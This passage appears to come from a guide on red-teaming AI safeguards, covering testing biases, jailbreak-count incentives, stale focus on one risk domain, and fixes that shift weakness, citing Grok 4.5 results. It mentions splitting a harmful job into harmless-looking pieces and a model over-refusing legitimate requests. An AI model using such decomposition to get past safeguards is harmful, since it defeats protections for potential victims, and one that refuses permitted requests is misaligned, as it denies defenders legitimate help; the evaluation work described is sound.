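A common mistake is to test what is easy to score. A program can check whether code runs much more easily than whether a long conversation would help someone manipulate a victim. If testers choose requests that suit their grader, the neglected domains will look safe because nobody has examined them properly. One sign of this mistake is that the number of tests in each domain depends on how good the available grader is instead of on the expected harm. Another is a report that covers many single answers but no whole conversations. Attackers can split a job into harmless-looking pieces, so Oathout and colleagues score the conversation as a whole.

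Rewarding testers for the number of jailbreaks they find similarly distorts how effort is divided between domains. Testers will return to the weakest domain and submit variations on one idea. Many of Grok 4.5's cyber jailbreaks seem to have been such variations. A manager can spot this by checking how many findings share the same components, and can count near-copies as one finding.

A developer may also keep focusing on a domain after the main risk has moved elsewhere. A team that built biology filters, for example, will have experts, test sets and a budget, which tend to stay in place. The warning sign is several rounds of testing that find nothing new while the budget stays the same. Before cutting the budget, the developer should run the same tests on an older version of the safeguard with known weaknesses. If the testers don't find those weaknesses, the tests are too weak to show that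 the current safeguard is strong.

Finally, a fix can shift weakness elsewhere. Retesting only biology would have made Grok 4.5 look like a complete success, although its safeguards in the other four domains were no harder to break than Grok 4.3's. A developer should also watch for rising misuse of its older models and for legitimate requests that the new filter blocks. Oathout and colleagues check for needless blocking by writing four versions of a request on each topic, from harmless to harmful, and testing whether the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. If it refuses all four, the fix is also hindering defenders.
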